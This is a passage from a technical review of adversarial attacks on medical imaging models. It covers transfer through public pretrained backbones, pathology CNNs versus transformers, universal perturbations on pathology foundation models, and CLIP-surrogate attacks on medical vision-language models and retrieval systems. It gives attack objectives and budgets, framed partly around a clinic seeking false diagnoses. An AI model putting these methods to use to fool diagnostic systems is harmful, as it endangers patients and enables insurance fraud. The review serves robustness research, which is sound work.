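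### Attacking through the public parent

In situation (a), the attacker has the image to be altered and a photograph network that the target's developers may have started from. The network can't score a disease, so the attacker disturbs its features instead. Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers that the network computes from image $x$ just before its final layer. The attacker uses PGD to raise

$$L(x, x') = 1 - \cos\big(g(x), g(x')\big),$$

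where $x'$ is the altered image. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. (The attacker has to begin with a little random noise, because the gradient is zero while the two images are identical.) If the fine-tuned model still relies on similar features, its answer should change as well.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) is an early test of attacks that transfer from a source model to a model fine-tuned from it. Perturbations transferred better between networks linked by fine-tuning than between networks trained independently. The paper also warns that someone could publish a pre-trained network in order to attack the models that others build on it.

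The formula above comes from *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, which found such attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones. Two details make this result less alarming for hospitals. First, only the last layers of some target models were trained, so the attacker had an exact copy of everything else. Medical developers often retrain the whole network, as Hirano and colleagues did. In the study, the attack worked in both cases, but full retraining made models much harder to fool with fine-tuned surrogates. Second, the attack outperformed a query attack that had only 10 queries per image, although the paper gives 1,000 to 100,000 as the range such attacks need.

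*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on vision transformers with 10 collections of everyday images. The method first attacks the network's lowest layer. If the features there don't change enough, it searches for the layers that are easiest to disturb and attacks those. When each pixel could change by up to 10 grey levels, fully fine-tuned models mislabelled 93.1% of the altered images on average, compared with 50.7% for an earlier method that used one universal pattern.

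These error rates would probably be lower for a medical classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, several of the attacked models were wrong about 90% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. If an attack scrambles the features of a classifier with two equally common classes until its predictions are no better than chance, the classifier will still be right half the time. The attack might push the error rate above 50% by moving each image away from its own diagnosis, but experiments with ten or a hundred classes can't show whether it would.

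The task also matters. For one of the three pre-training methods, the error rate was above 95% on cars, birds and food but only 37.1% on photographed house numbers, which look quite unlike most ImageNet photographs. The house-number error rate rose to 78.0% when the developer used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Full fine-tuning on images unlike those used in pre-training, such as scans, may therefore remove some of the shared weakness.

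Zheng and colleagues also attacked models fine-tuned from an adversarially trained network, using that same network to compute the perturbations. Error rates fell well below 30% with full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. This suggests that hospitals could share a robust starting network and keep some of its robustness even when the attacker downloads the same file.

Other work has extended the approach. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) builds universal patterns on public image encoders. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) measured how disturbed features affect several tasks at once, such as classification and depth estimation. Most of these attacks aim only for a wrong answer, but a fraudulent clinic needs a particular one. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) addresses this harder problem and counts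 an attack as a success only if the model gives the label the attacker intended.

### One medical test, on CT scans

A non-exhaustive search found only one medical test of situation (a). In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked models built on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that outlines objects in photographs. One of these models outlines organs on abdominal CT images. The attacker had SAM and the CT image to be altered, but no other CT images and no access to the medical model.

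Researchers score such outlines with the Dice coefficient, which compares the area $A$ marked by the model with the correct area $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

The score is 100% for a perfect match and 0% when the areas don't overlap. The medical model scored 81.88% on unaltered images. A standard attack on SAM's features, using an iterative version of FGSM that changes each pixel by at most 10 grey levels, reduced this to 40.83%. The paper's method reduced it to 5.22%.

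Their method adds two things to the standard attack. It starts from a universal pattern built on 20,000 everyday photographs, and it adds random variation to the features while computing the perturbation, to imitate the unknown changes that fine-tuning made. On CT images, the random variation alone lowered the score to 6.34%, while the universal pattern alone lowered it only to 37.54%.

This is good evidence that features learned from photographs can persist in a medical model and that an outsider can exploit them. But a diagnostic classifier might be harder to attack. The CT model's developers had adapted SAM's image encoder with LoRA, so the original weights were still inside it. Outlining an organ also requires the right answer at thousands of pixels, so general disruption is enough to ruin the score, while a classifier gives a single answer that may still be correct. A model that can't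 find the liver is also visibly broken, so this attack wouldn't suit someone who wants a believable false diagnosis. The main results also lack a random-noise control.

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reported stronger attacks through SAM's encoder, but none of its five test datasets was medical.

The missing experiment for classifiers would take little effort. A researcher could download the original ImageNet version of Inception-v3, use it to perturb retinal photographs by at most 2.55 grey levels so that their features are disrupted, and measure the AUC of one of the pre-trained retinal classifiers that Bortsova and colleagues published, with shuffled perturbations as a control. A surrogate that had also been trained to grade retinas lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. Testing the ImageNet-only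 network would show how much of that damage an attacker can do without medical training data.

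## Are vision transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks in pathology?

Vision transformers withstand very small perturbations better than ordinary convolutional networks, but there is little evidence that they withstand larger ones or attacks computed on another transformer. The claim that transformers are safer comes mainly from *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022), which called them "orders of magnitude more robust" and recommended that pathology products rely on them.

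### From tiles to a patient

A digital slide can have more than a billion pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Software therefore cuts it into tiles (also called patches), processes each one and combines the results, a step called pooling. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used tiles 512 pixels wide, discarded blurry and empty ones, evened out the staining colours and picked 100 at random from each slide. They pooled the tile scores by averaging them.

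Averaging limits what an attacker can do with a few tiles. Suppose every tile scores 0.8 for one type of cancer and the threshold is 0.5. Even if the attack pushes each altered tile to zero, the attacker must alter a share $f$ of the tiles such that

$$0.8\,(1 - f) < 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad f > 0.375.$$

That is 38 of the 100 tiles. An attacker who doesn't know which tiles the software will pick has to alter about 38% of the slide.

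Someone with the slide file could alter the whole slide. In Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' tests, PGD took about 2.5 seconds per tile on a convolutional network. At that rate, 10,000 tiles would take about seven hours, while FGSM would take about 13 minutes for the same number.

Averaging across tiles no longer helps once the attacker has altered every tile, because random errors tend to cancel out but the attack pushes all the tiles towards wrong answers. In *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise seven classes of brain-tumour tissue and tested it on 60 patients. White-box PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255 cut its accuracy from 83.1% to 5.5% on single tiles and from 90.0% to 3.3% (two of 60) on patients.

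Other systems use attention pooling, which *Active Learning Enhances Classification of Histopathology Whole Slide Images* (2023) describes as a weighted average:

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k h_k.$$

Here $h_k$ is the list of features computed from tile $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the tile's weight, which also depends on those features. *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) reports that a tiny number of tiles receive most of the weight. An attacker who can identify those tiles could perturb only them. Judging by the formula, an attacker could also perturb an unimportant tile so that its weight rises.

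In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) altered one randomly chosen tile per slide, about 0.1% of its tiles, by at most 4/255. They had full access to the feature extractor and the pooling network, but not to the final classifier. One model's accuracy at detecting tumours in lymph nodes fell from 98.3% to 41.8%, while another's accuracy at classifying kidney cancer types never fell below 92.7%. The abstract mentions drops of up to 20%, but the results include much larger ones. Attacks succeeded more often on healthy slides than on slides with tumours, probably because a single tile that looks like a tumour can make the whole slide positive. It may therefore take fewer altered tiles to make a healthy slide look cancerous than to hide a tumour.

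### Kidney and stomach cancer

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained networks to tell apart three types of kidney cancer and to separate diffuse from intestinal stomach cancer. For kidney cancer, they trained on slides from 897 patients in a public American collection and tested on slides from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany. For stomach cancer, they trained on slides from 191 patients in the same collection and tested on slides from 249 patients in Bern, Switzerland.

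On unaltered slides, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer performed about equally well. Their AUCs were 0.960 and 0.958 for kidney cancer, and 0.782 and 0.768 for stomach cancer. The researchers then ran white-box PGD with three budgets. They also repeated the test on networks that had gone through adversarial training, using PGD at the largest of these budgets. The kidney AUCs were:

| Network | No attack | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 |
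|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

With ordinary training, the transformer was clearly more robust than the ResNet. The difference was even larger on stomach cancer, where the ResNet's AUC fell to 0.380, 0.029 and 0.000 as the perturbation budget grew, and the transformer was significantly more robust at every budget.

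But adversarial training helped more than switching to a transformer. The adversarially trained ResNet had a higher kidney AUC under attack than either transformer. On stomach cancer, the adversarially trained transformer did better than that ResNet at the two larger attack budgets, with an AUC of 0.657 against 0.595 at the largest.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy more when it uses larger perturbations. Malik and colleagues trained against perturbations of 8/255 with a method that accounts for which tiles come from the same slide and patient. The share of patients classified correctly from unaltered images fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and it was also 76.7% under PGD. A simpler version that treated each tile separately reached only 55.0% on unaltered images.

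### Budgets below one grey level

The three budgets in the kidney table are extremely small. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues don't state the intensity scale, but if it runs from 0 to 1, the largest budget is 0.38 of an 8-bit grey level. Rounding the images to 8 bits would erase such changes, so the results show how sensitive the networks are but don't show how well a usable attack would work.

The researchers also tried a budget of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, but nothing in between. They measured the attack success rate on 450 kidney tiles and included BiT, a larger convolutional network pre-trained on more photographs:

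| Attack and budget | ResNet-50 | BiT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.0015 | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Square, 0.0015 | 24.0% | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Square, 0.1 | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack, 0.0015 | 48.7% | 56.9% | 13.3% |
| AutoAttack, 0.1 | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

Square is a query attack that changes square areas of the image, and AutoAttack combines several methods, including Square and PGD. FGSM and FAB, another gradient-based method, gave similar results. At the three small budgets, these five attacks succeeded roughly 3.5 to 10 times as often against the ResNet as against the transformer, a large gap but not "orders of magnitude".

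At a budget of 0.1, the transformer's advantage was almost gone and may have disappeared completely. Square and AutoAttack had the same success rate as each other on each network, which suggests that both had reached a ceiling, possibly the share of tiles that the network labelled correctly before the attack. If so, both attacks made the transformer mislabel every tile it had originally labelled correctly.

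Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues regard a perturbation of 0.1 as close to the smallest a person can see. They based this on one doctor, who looked at three tiles with noise at 50 strengths. The estimated detection threshold was 0.19 for perturbations computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for those computed on the transformer. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these thresholds would equal 48 and 33 grey levels, which a person could normally see easily. The true scale may therefore be narrower, which would make the small budgets even smaller.

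Convolutional networks can be fooled by tiny changes to an image. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with ImageNet pre-training to detect tumour cells in 2,035 tiles of breast tissue. The network had an AUC of 0.96, but white-box PGD changed its answer every time, even with a limit of half a grey level, which they describe as the least that can change a stored pixel value.

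Foote and colleagues also built a universal perturbation that made the network miss the tumour in 319 of 376 tiles it had previously classified correctly. They tested this pattern only on tumour tiles, so it may push every tile towards "no tumour". A pathologist labelled 20 tumour tiles and their individually perturbed copies, twice each, and found tumour in 17 and then 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the copies both times. The perturbations evidently didn't change the pathologist's diagnoses, but the test didn't measure whether they were noticeable. The researchers didn't test a transformer, a transfer attack or a whole slide.

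*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) compared four small networks on seven image collections, including tissue and blood-cell images, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Three were transformers, and the fourth, ABMIL, used attention pooling without a transformer. All four lost most of their performance. ABMIL ranked best on average under PGD, keeping 30% of its original performance, compared with 18% for the best-ranked transformer. The study didn't include a standard convolutional network. Its networks also had fewer than a million weights and only 50 training images per class, so the results provide little evidence about large pathology models.

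In Hasan and colleagues' malaria study, white-box PGD with perturbations of up to 0.03, or about 8 grey levels, reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network and two kinds of transformer to zero.

### Why might a transformer resist small changes?

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues offer several explanations. The transformer had smaller gradients, so a small change to a pixel affected its loss less. It also separated the types of cancer more clearly, with features from tiles of the same type closer together and those from different types further apart, and the groups stayed more distinct under attack. After an attack, maps of the important image regions spread out in the ResNet but didn't visibly change in the transformer.

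Some of these findings describe the transformer's robustness without explaining it, just as the steep loss surfaces discussed earlier mostly described fragility. The separation before the attack is more informative, because a perturbation might have to shift an image further to change its classification. But the separation didn't give the transformer a higher AUC on unaltered slides, and the researchers didn't test whether increasing it makes a network more robust.

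They also suggest that transformers rely less on fine detail, such as edges, because they process an image in small squares. *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* offers some support, since it found that transformers relied more on shape and did better in robustness tests, although convolutional networks were more accurate on unaltered images. One result in the pathology study counts against this explanation. An attack called AdvDrop, which removes fine detail instead of adding noise, still fooled the transformer on 45% to 62% of tiles, compared with 56% to 69% for the ResNet. Removing fine detail should have done less damage if the transformer made little use of it.

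### Design or training?

BiT was meant to test whether the transformer's larger size or more extensive pre-training explained its advantage. BiT was no more robust than ResNet-50 overall, so adding weights and pre-training on more photographs aren't enough to make a convolutional network robust. But training can also differ in other ways, such as the optimiser and the random changes made to training images.

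On everyday photographs, model size and training seem to matter a great deal. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, trained with the same methods, were indistinguishable in their robustness to PGD and AutoAttack. A review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), concludes that early claims for transformers often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Nobody appears to have repeated Bai and colleagues' matched comparison on pathology slides.

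The choice of attack also affects the ranking. *MIMIR* (2023) reports that an earlier study found ResNets more robust than transformers of the same size under FGSM but less robust under PGD. None of the six attacks in the pathology study was designed specifically for transformers, unlike Patch-Fool, which perturbs selected squares of the image to disrupt the transformer's attention. *AMGAA* reports that transformers may be more vulnerable to Patch-Fool than convolutional networks are. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that transformers also lost much more accuracy than ResNets after slight changes to an image's phase, which encodes the positions of its wave-like patterns.

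A hospital could reasonably count the kidney and stomach results in a transformer's favour when choosing between two ordinarily trained networks. The results don't justify leaving out adversarial training or other protection, because the transformer's advantage has only been shown against a few general-purpose attacks limited to very small perturbations.

### When both models are transformers

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' main results don't include a transfer attack, since Square, which they call "black-box", is a query attack.

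Other studies suggest that perturbations transfer less easily between models with different designs. *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models* cites work by Mahmood and colleagues in which perturbed images didn't transfer easily between convolutional networks and transformers. In the malaria study, the uncompressed transformer was about as accurate as the compressed one on images perturbed using the convolutional surrogate (82% against 81%), so compression doesn't explain their resistance. But Hasan and colleagues didn't test a transformer surrogate, which an attacker who suspected the target was a transformer would use.

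An attacker who can't guess whether the target is a convolutional network or a transformer could use a surrogate that combines both designs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) tested networks that outline structures in three-dimensional scans. Perturbations made on SwinUNETR, a hybrid of the two designs, transferred best on all three collections of scans. The transformer-based UNETR tended to be the most robust target.

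Attacks made on one transformer may be much more effective against other transformers. *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports strong transfer between transformers on photographs when the attack is designed for them. Curl and colleagues found success rates above 90% between transformers on medical images, but without fine-tuning, and they did not test transfer between transformers and convolutional networks.

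Pathology has largely moved to transformers since 2022. Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked 23 models in *THUNDER*, note that most recent image encoders in the field are variants of the vision transformer with similar designs and training objectives. A transformer would therefore be the obvious surrogate for an attacker, and *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes attacks that exploit this shared design.

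## Do attacks transfer to medical foundation models and vision-language models?

Perturbations transfer well between the large pathology models that many developers now build on. It is less certain whether they also transfer from models trained on everyday images to medical vision-language models, because most tests lack controls to show how much of the effect came from the attack.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data whose features are reused for many tasks. A hospital might download one trained on tissue slides, run its own slides through it, and train separate small classifiers on the output to find tumours, identify the type of tissue and predict whether a drug will work. The encoder is the part of the model that turns an image into a list of features. Developers often keep it frozen, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged and train only the classifiers.

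### One encoder behind many classifiers

An attacker who has the encoder can perturb an image to disrupt the features the encoder extracts, as in the attacks through a public parent network described earlier. Every classifier built on that encoder then receives the disrupted features, whichever condition it is meant to diagnose.

Pulfer and colleagues call this a task-agnostic attack. They compare it with an attack computed for one particular task by calculating

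$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{P_{agnostic} - P_{clean}}{P_{specific} - P_{clean}},$$

where $P$ is the model's performance, such as its accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on unaltered images, 10% after an attack designed for it and 30% after a task-agnostic attack. Then $\eta$ is 60/80, or 75%. In their example on DINOv2, a public encoder for everyday images, the task-agnostic attack spoiled both the label and the outline of an object, while an attack designed for one of these tasks did less harm to the other. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, describe an attack on general-purpose encoders that harmed five kinds of task, from classification to judging depth.

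An attacker with full access to the encoder can also choose which features the altered image will have. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, altered retinal photographs until their features closely matched those of a photograph with a different diagnosis. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 81.3% on unaltered photographs to between 5% and 6% on altered ones. It gave the grade the attacker wanted 74% to 76% of the time. Even a perfect match could hardly have raised that rate much, because the transformer misgraded almost a fifth of unaltered photographs.

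This was a white-box attack, but an outsider who downloads the same unmodified encoder has nearly the same access. An attacker who can't identify the encoder has to rely on transfer between encoders.

### A pattern made on one pathology model

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this in October 2025, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. They built universal perturbations by disrupting the features of many tiles at once. Writing $g(x)$ for an encoder's features for tile $x$, they looked for the pattern $v$ that minimised

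$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \cos\big(g(x),\, g(x+v)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |v_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The cosine falls as the altered features diverge from the originals, and the formula doesn't use diagnoses. The researchers used only 900 tiles of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes such as fat, muscle and tumour. Building a pattern took about 13 minutes on one graphics card, and using all 100,000 tiles in the collection didn't make it noticeably stronger.

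The test covered seven pathology encoders, all of them vision transformers: UNI2-h, Prov-GigaPath, Virchow, Virchow2, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini. For each one, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of unaltered tiles, then added the pattern to tiles from 50 other patients. A pattern made on UNI2-h gave these results:

| Target | Kind of attack | Accuracy on unaltered tiles | Accuracy with the pattern | Share of accuracy removed |
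|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | White-box | 97.37% | 12.27% | 87% |
| Virchow2 | Transfer | 97.23% | 25.52% | 74% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Transfer | 96.42% | 48.69% | 50% |

Random guessing among nine classes would be right 11.1% of the time, so the attack left UNI2-h with almost no useful information. The transfer results are also severe, given that different developers built the three encoders and the attacker used a single pattern for every tile.

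The paper uses a large perturbation budget, with $\epsilon$ set to 20. Its formula for the step size divides this by 255, so the unit is grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues used 2.55 grey levels in most of their experiments, about an eighth as much. Wang and colleagues describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they don't report a test with pathologists.

Random noise with the same limit had a negligible effect. This comparison favours the attack a little, because the noise was spread evenly between −20 and 20, which gives a typical change of

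$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 11.5 \text{ grey levels},$$

while many values in the computed pattern sat at the limit of 20. A shuffled copy of the pattern would have been a fairer control. But the difference between almost no effect and a loss of half or more of the accuracy is too large for strength alone to be a likely explanation.

The researchers also added the pattern, unchanged, to tiles of six other cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection. Accuracy fell by about 20 points across all the encoders. The pattern works on tissue it wasn't built for, but apparently much less well.

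### Strength on the surrogate against transfer

Making the pattern stronger against UNI2-h often made it weaker against other encoders. Wang and colleagues found this in three ways.

While computing the pattern, the researchers randomly hid parts of each tile and ignored some of the transformer's attention calculations. Without these steps, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other encoders, probably because it had come to depend on details of attention that the encoders don't share.

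Step size also mattered. In the main experiment, the steps were large enough for a pixel value to move a total of ten times the budget by going back and forth within it. Larger steps kept increasing the damage to UNI2-h, but the damage to the other encoders peaked at the main experiment's step size and then declined.

The researchers also built patterns on several encoders at once, switching encoders every eight steps. As they added encoders to this pool, the patterns did broader and more even damage to encoders outside it, but less damage to each encoder inside it. An attacker who knew that a hospital used Virchow2 would therefore do best to build the pattern on Virchow2 alone, while one who didn't know which encoder the hospital used would do better with a varied pool.

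The patterns may transfer partly because the encoders are trained in similar ways. Most pathology encoders learn by self-supervision, which uses unlabelled images and may, for example, have the network predict hidden parts of them. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) found that transformers trained on photographs with DINO, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2, were especially vulnerable to perturbations computed on another DINO transformer.

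### What the pathology result leaves open

The pattern would be more useful for sabotage than for fraud, because an attacker couldn't count on it to produce a particular diagnosis. It spread the classifier's wrong answers over many classes, and the spread differed between encoders.

The researchers made more directed attacks with access to UNI2-h and its classifier. A pattern built for one tissue class reduced accuracy on new tiles of that class from 97.37% to 29.80% and had little effect on other classes. A perturbation computed for one tile always fooled the classifier on that tile, but adding such perturbations to other tiles left accuracy at 95.00%. These were white-box attacks, so they don't show whether a directed attack would transfer to another model.

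The experiment also added the pattern to tiles that software had already cut out. The pattern often contains a visible grid that lines up with the small squares the transformer divides a tile into. An attacker altering a whole slide would have to guess where the hospital's software would cut it and at what magnification, or the grid would be misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested only single tiles, but they expect models that combine tiles into a whole-slide diagnosis to fail as well. This is plausible, since a pattern repeated on every tile wouldn't average out, but it needs testing.

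Every surrogate in this study was a pathology model. The attack is realistic because anyone can download these encoders, but the study doesn't show whether an attack built on a model of everyday images would also work. A direct test would build the pattern on DINOv2 and apply it to UNI2-h. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used DINOv2 as a surrogate against a medical model, and no transfer test on a foundation model for retinal photographs.

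### How a vision-language model reads a scan

There is more evidence about everyday-image surrogates for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In these models, an encoder turns the image into features, a small connecting network converts them into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

Many open models use an encoder from CLIP, a family of public models trained to match images with captions, so attackers usually choose CLIP as the surrogate. The attack transfers only if the perturbation changes the features in the target's encoder enough to alter what the language model writes.

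Neither step is certain. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, divided images into small squares, found the fifth that mattered most to each model, and measured how far two models agreed. Their measure is the number of squares chosen by both models divided by the number chosen by either. Two random selections of a fifth of the squares would score about

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.11.$$

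The pair of CLIP and SigLIP, another public encoder trained on images and text, scored 0.156, only slightly better than chance. CLIP and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, scored 0.112, even though LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model of the same design. A perturbation concentrated on the parts of the image that are important to CLIP may therefore miss the parts that determine the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues improved transfer by concentrating the perturbation on the regions that matched a caption of the image, but success still depended heavily on whether the target and surrogate had the same type of encoder. On everyday images, their attack spoiled 99.8% of the captions written by OpenFlamingo, which has the same type of encoder as the surrogate, compared with 38.6% for BLIP-2 and 33.2% for Kimi-VL, which have different encoders. As with the retinal classifiers that shared ImageNet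 weights, an attacker gains a great deal by correctly guessing what the target was built from.

### CLIP surrogates against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest medical test with everyday-image surrogates. Its attack, MedFocusLeak, uses four general-purpose CLIP models as surrogates. This is close to situation (a) because none of them was trained specifically on medical images.

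Software first marks the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, and the attack perturbs only areas outside it. The perturbation is designed to push the features of those areas towards a false diagnosis and is also meant to draw the model's attention to them. Each pixel could change by at most 16 grey levels (16/255).

Ghosh and colleagues used 1,000 images and six targets. InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL are open general-purpose models, BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1 are medical ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are commercial products. A GPT model graded the results from 0 to 1:

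| Images | InternVL | Qwen2.5-VL | BioMedLlama-Vision | MedVLM-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Skin | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Mammogram | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| MRI | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ultrasound | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
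| Average of the six | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper marks the ultrasound results for BioMedLlama-Vision and GPT-5 as "predicted" without explaining why, so these two figures may not be measurements.)

It would be easy to read the last column as saying that the attack makes GPT-5 misdiagnose about half of all scans. But these scores aren't misclassification rates. The grading model compares the target's answer for the altered scan with its answer for the original. Its instructions define the scale roughly as follows:

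| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.7 and above | An important diagnostic detail has changed, and the answer is still about the same kind of scan |
| 0.4–0.6 | The change is partial or ambiguous, and may be only a rephrasing |
| 0.2–0.3 | The wording has changed but the clinical meaning has not |
| 0.0–0.1 | The answer describes a different kind of scan or adds unrelated findings |

GPT-5's average of 0.48 is in the ambiguous range. The attack might have produced a doubtful result on nearly every scan, or succeeded clearly on about half and failed on the rest. The grading model also isn't given the correct diagnosis, so it would count a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a success.

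A language model can describe the same scan differently on two occasions, but the paper doesn't report a control that compares two answers about the same unaltered scan, or one that uses a scan with random noise. Its other results conflict on how much this variation matters. Cutting the perturbation budget to 4/255 lowered the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 0.48 to 0.33, which suggests that part of the score has little to do with the attack. But leaving out the largest CLIP surrogate lowered Gemini's score to 0.04, and it should not have fallen that far if ordinary variation between answers contributed much.

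The paper also reports a simpler test on 100 chest X-rays, in which the target had to choose a diagnosis and any wrong choice counted as a success for the attack. The success rate was above 90% for BioMedLlama-Vision. Without the error rate on unaltered X-rays, it isn't possible to calculate how many of those mistakes the attack caused.

### Images alone, and models that reason

MedFocusLeak combines an image part and a text part. When Ghosh and colleagues used each part on its own, the scores were lower:

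| Version | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image part only | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Text part only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

With only the image part of the attack, the scores for Gemini and MedVLM-R1 were in the range that means no change in clinical meaning. How much this matters depends on what the text part does, which the paper describes inconsistently. It defines an attacker who can change the user's question, but says the original and altered images were evaluated with the same question. If the attack needs an altered question, a clinic that only uploads an image to an insurer's software can't use it, and the first row applies. If the text only helps the attacker compute the image perturbation, the last row applies.

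Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, which reason in steps before answering, had lower scores, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives some protection. That may be right, but the models also differ in many other ways, including their encoders and how they prepare images, and GPT-5 scored the same as Gemini on average. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and off would be more informative.

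### How clinicians rated the results

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 cases per image type for each of three attacks. They scored each case from 1 to 5 for the effect on the text and for image quality. A text score of 3 meant mildly misleading, and 5 meant likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. An image score of 3 meant the changes were noticeable but the scan could still be interpreted, and 5 meant the scan looked identical to the original.

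| Attack | Harmful effect on the text | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocusLeak | 3.94 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| M-Attack | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The other two attacks were designed for everyday images. The interns evidently thought FOA-Attack badly damaged the scans, which supports Ghosh and colleagues' view that a perturbation hidden in a colourful photograph can be obvious on a grey scan.

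The ratings also support the claim that MedFocusLeak's false answers could be dangerous, without relying on a language model as the judge. They fit less well with the paper's description of the perturbations as imperceptible, because the average of 3.5 is closer to "noticeable" than to "identical". However, the interns compared each image with the original, which a doctor in a clinic would not have.

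### What does a 61% success rate on chest X-rays mean?

Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack on 100 chest X-rays, using one general-purpose CLIP model as the surrogate and GPT-4.1 as the target. GPT-4.1 had to classify each X-ray as normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia or lung opacity, and it misdiagnosed 61% of the altered images.

But the paper gives no error rate for the unaltered X-rays. The set contained equal numbers of the four categories, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. The categories also overlap, because the question defined lung opacity as any abnormal shadow, and COVID-19 can cause such shadows too. If GPT-4.1 had misdiagnosed 40% of the unaltered X-rays, the attack would have overturned about

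$$\frac{0.61 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 35\%$$

of its correct answers. If it had misdiagnosed 61% of them, the attack might have achieved nothing.

The same paper does give this baseline for small everyday photographs. The attack raised the share that GPT-4o mislabelled from 2.2% to 32.0%, and the share that Gemini 2.0 Flash mislabelled from 8.0% to 31.8%. Perturbations made on a general-purpose CLIP surrogate can therefore fool commercial models on a substantial minority of images. We can't tell from the X-ray experiment whether the rate is similar in radiology.

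### Medical systems that look up similar reports

In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that looks up medical reports before answering. Its retriever, a CLIP-style medical model, searches a library for the five reports that best match an X-ray, and a vision-language model then answers using those reports and the image. An attack that makes a healthy X-ray resemble descriptions of pneumonia will cause the retriever to fetch pneumonia reports, which can mislead the vision-language model.

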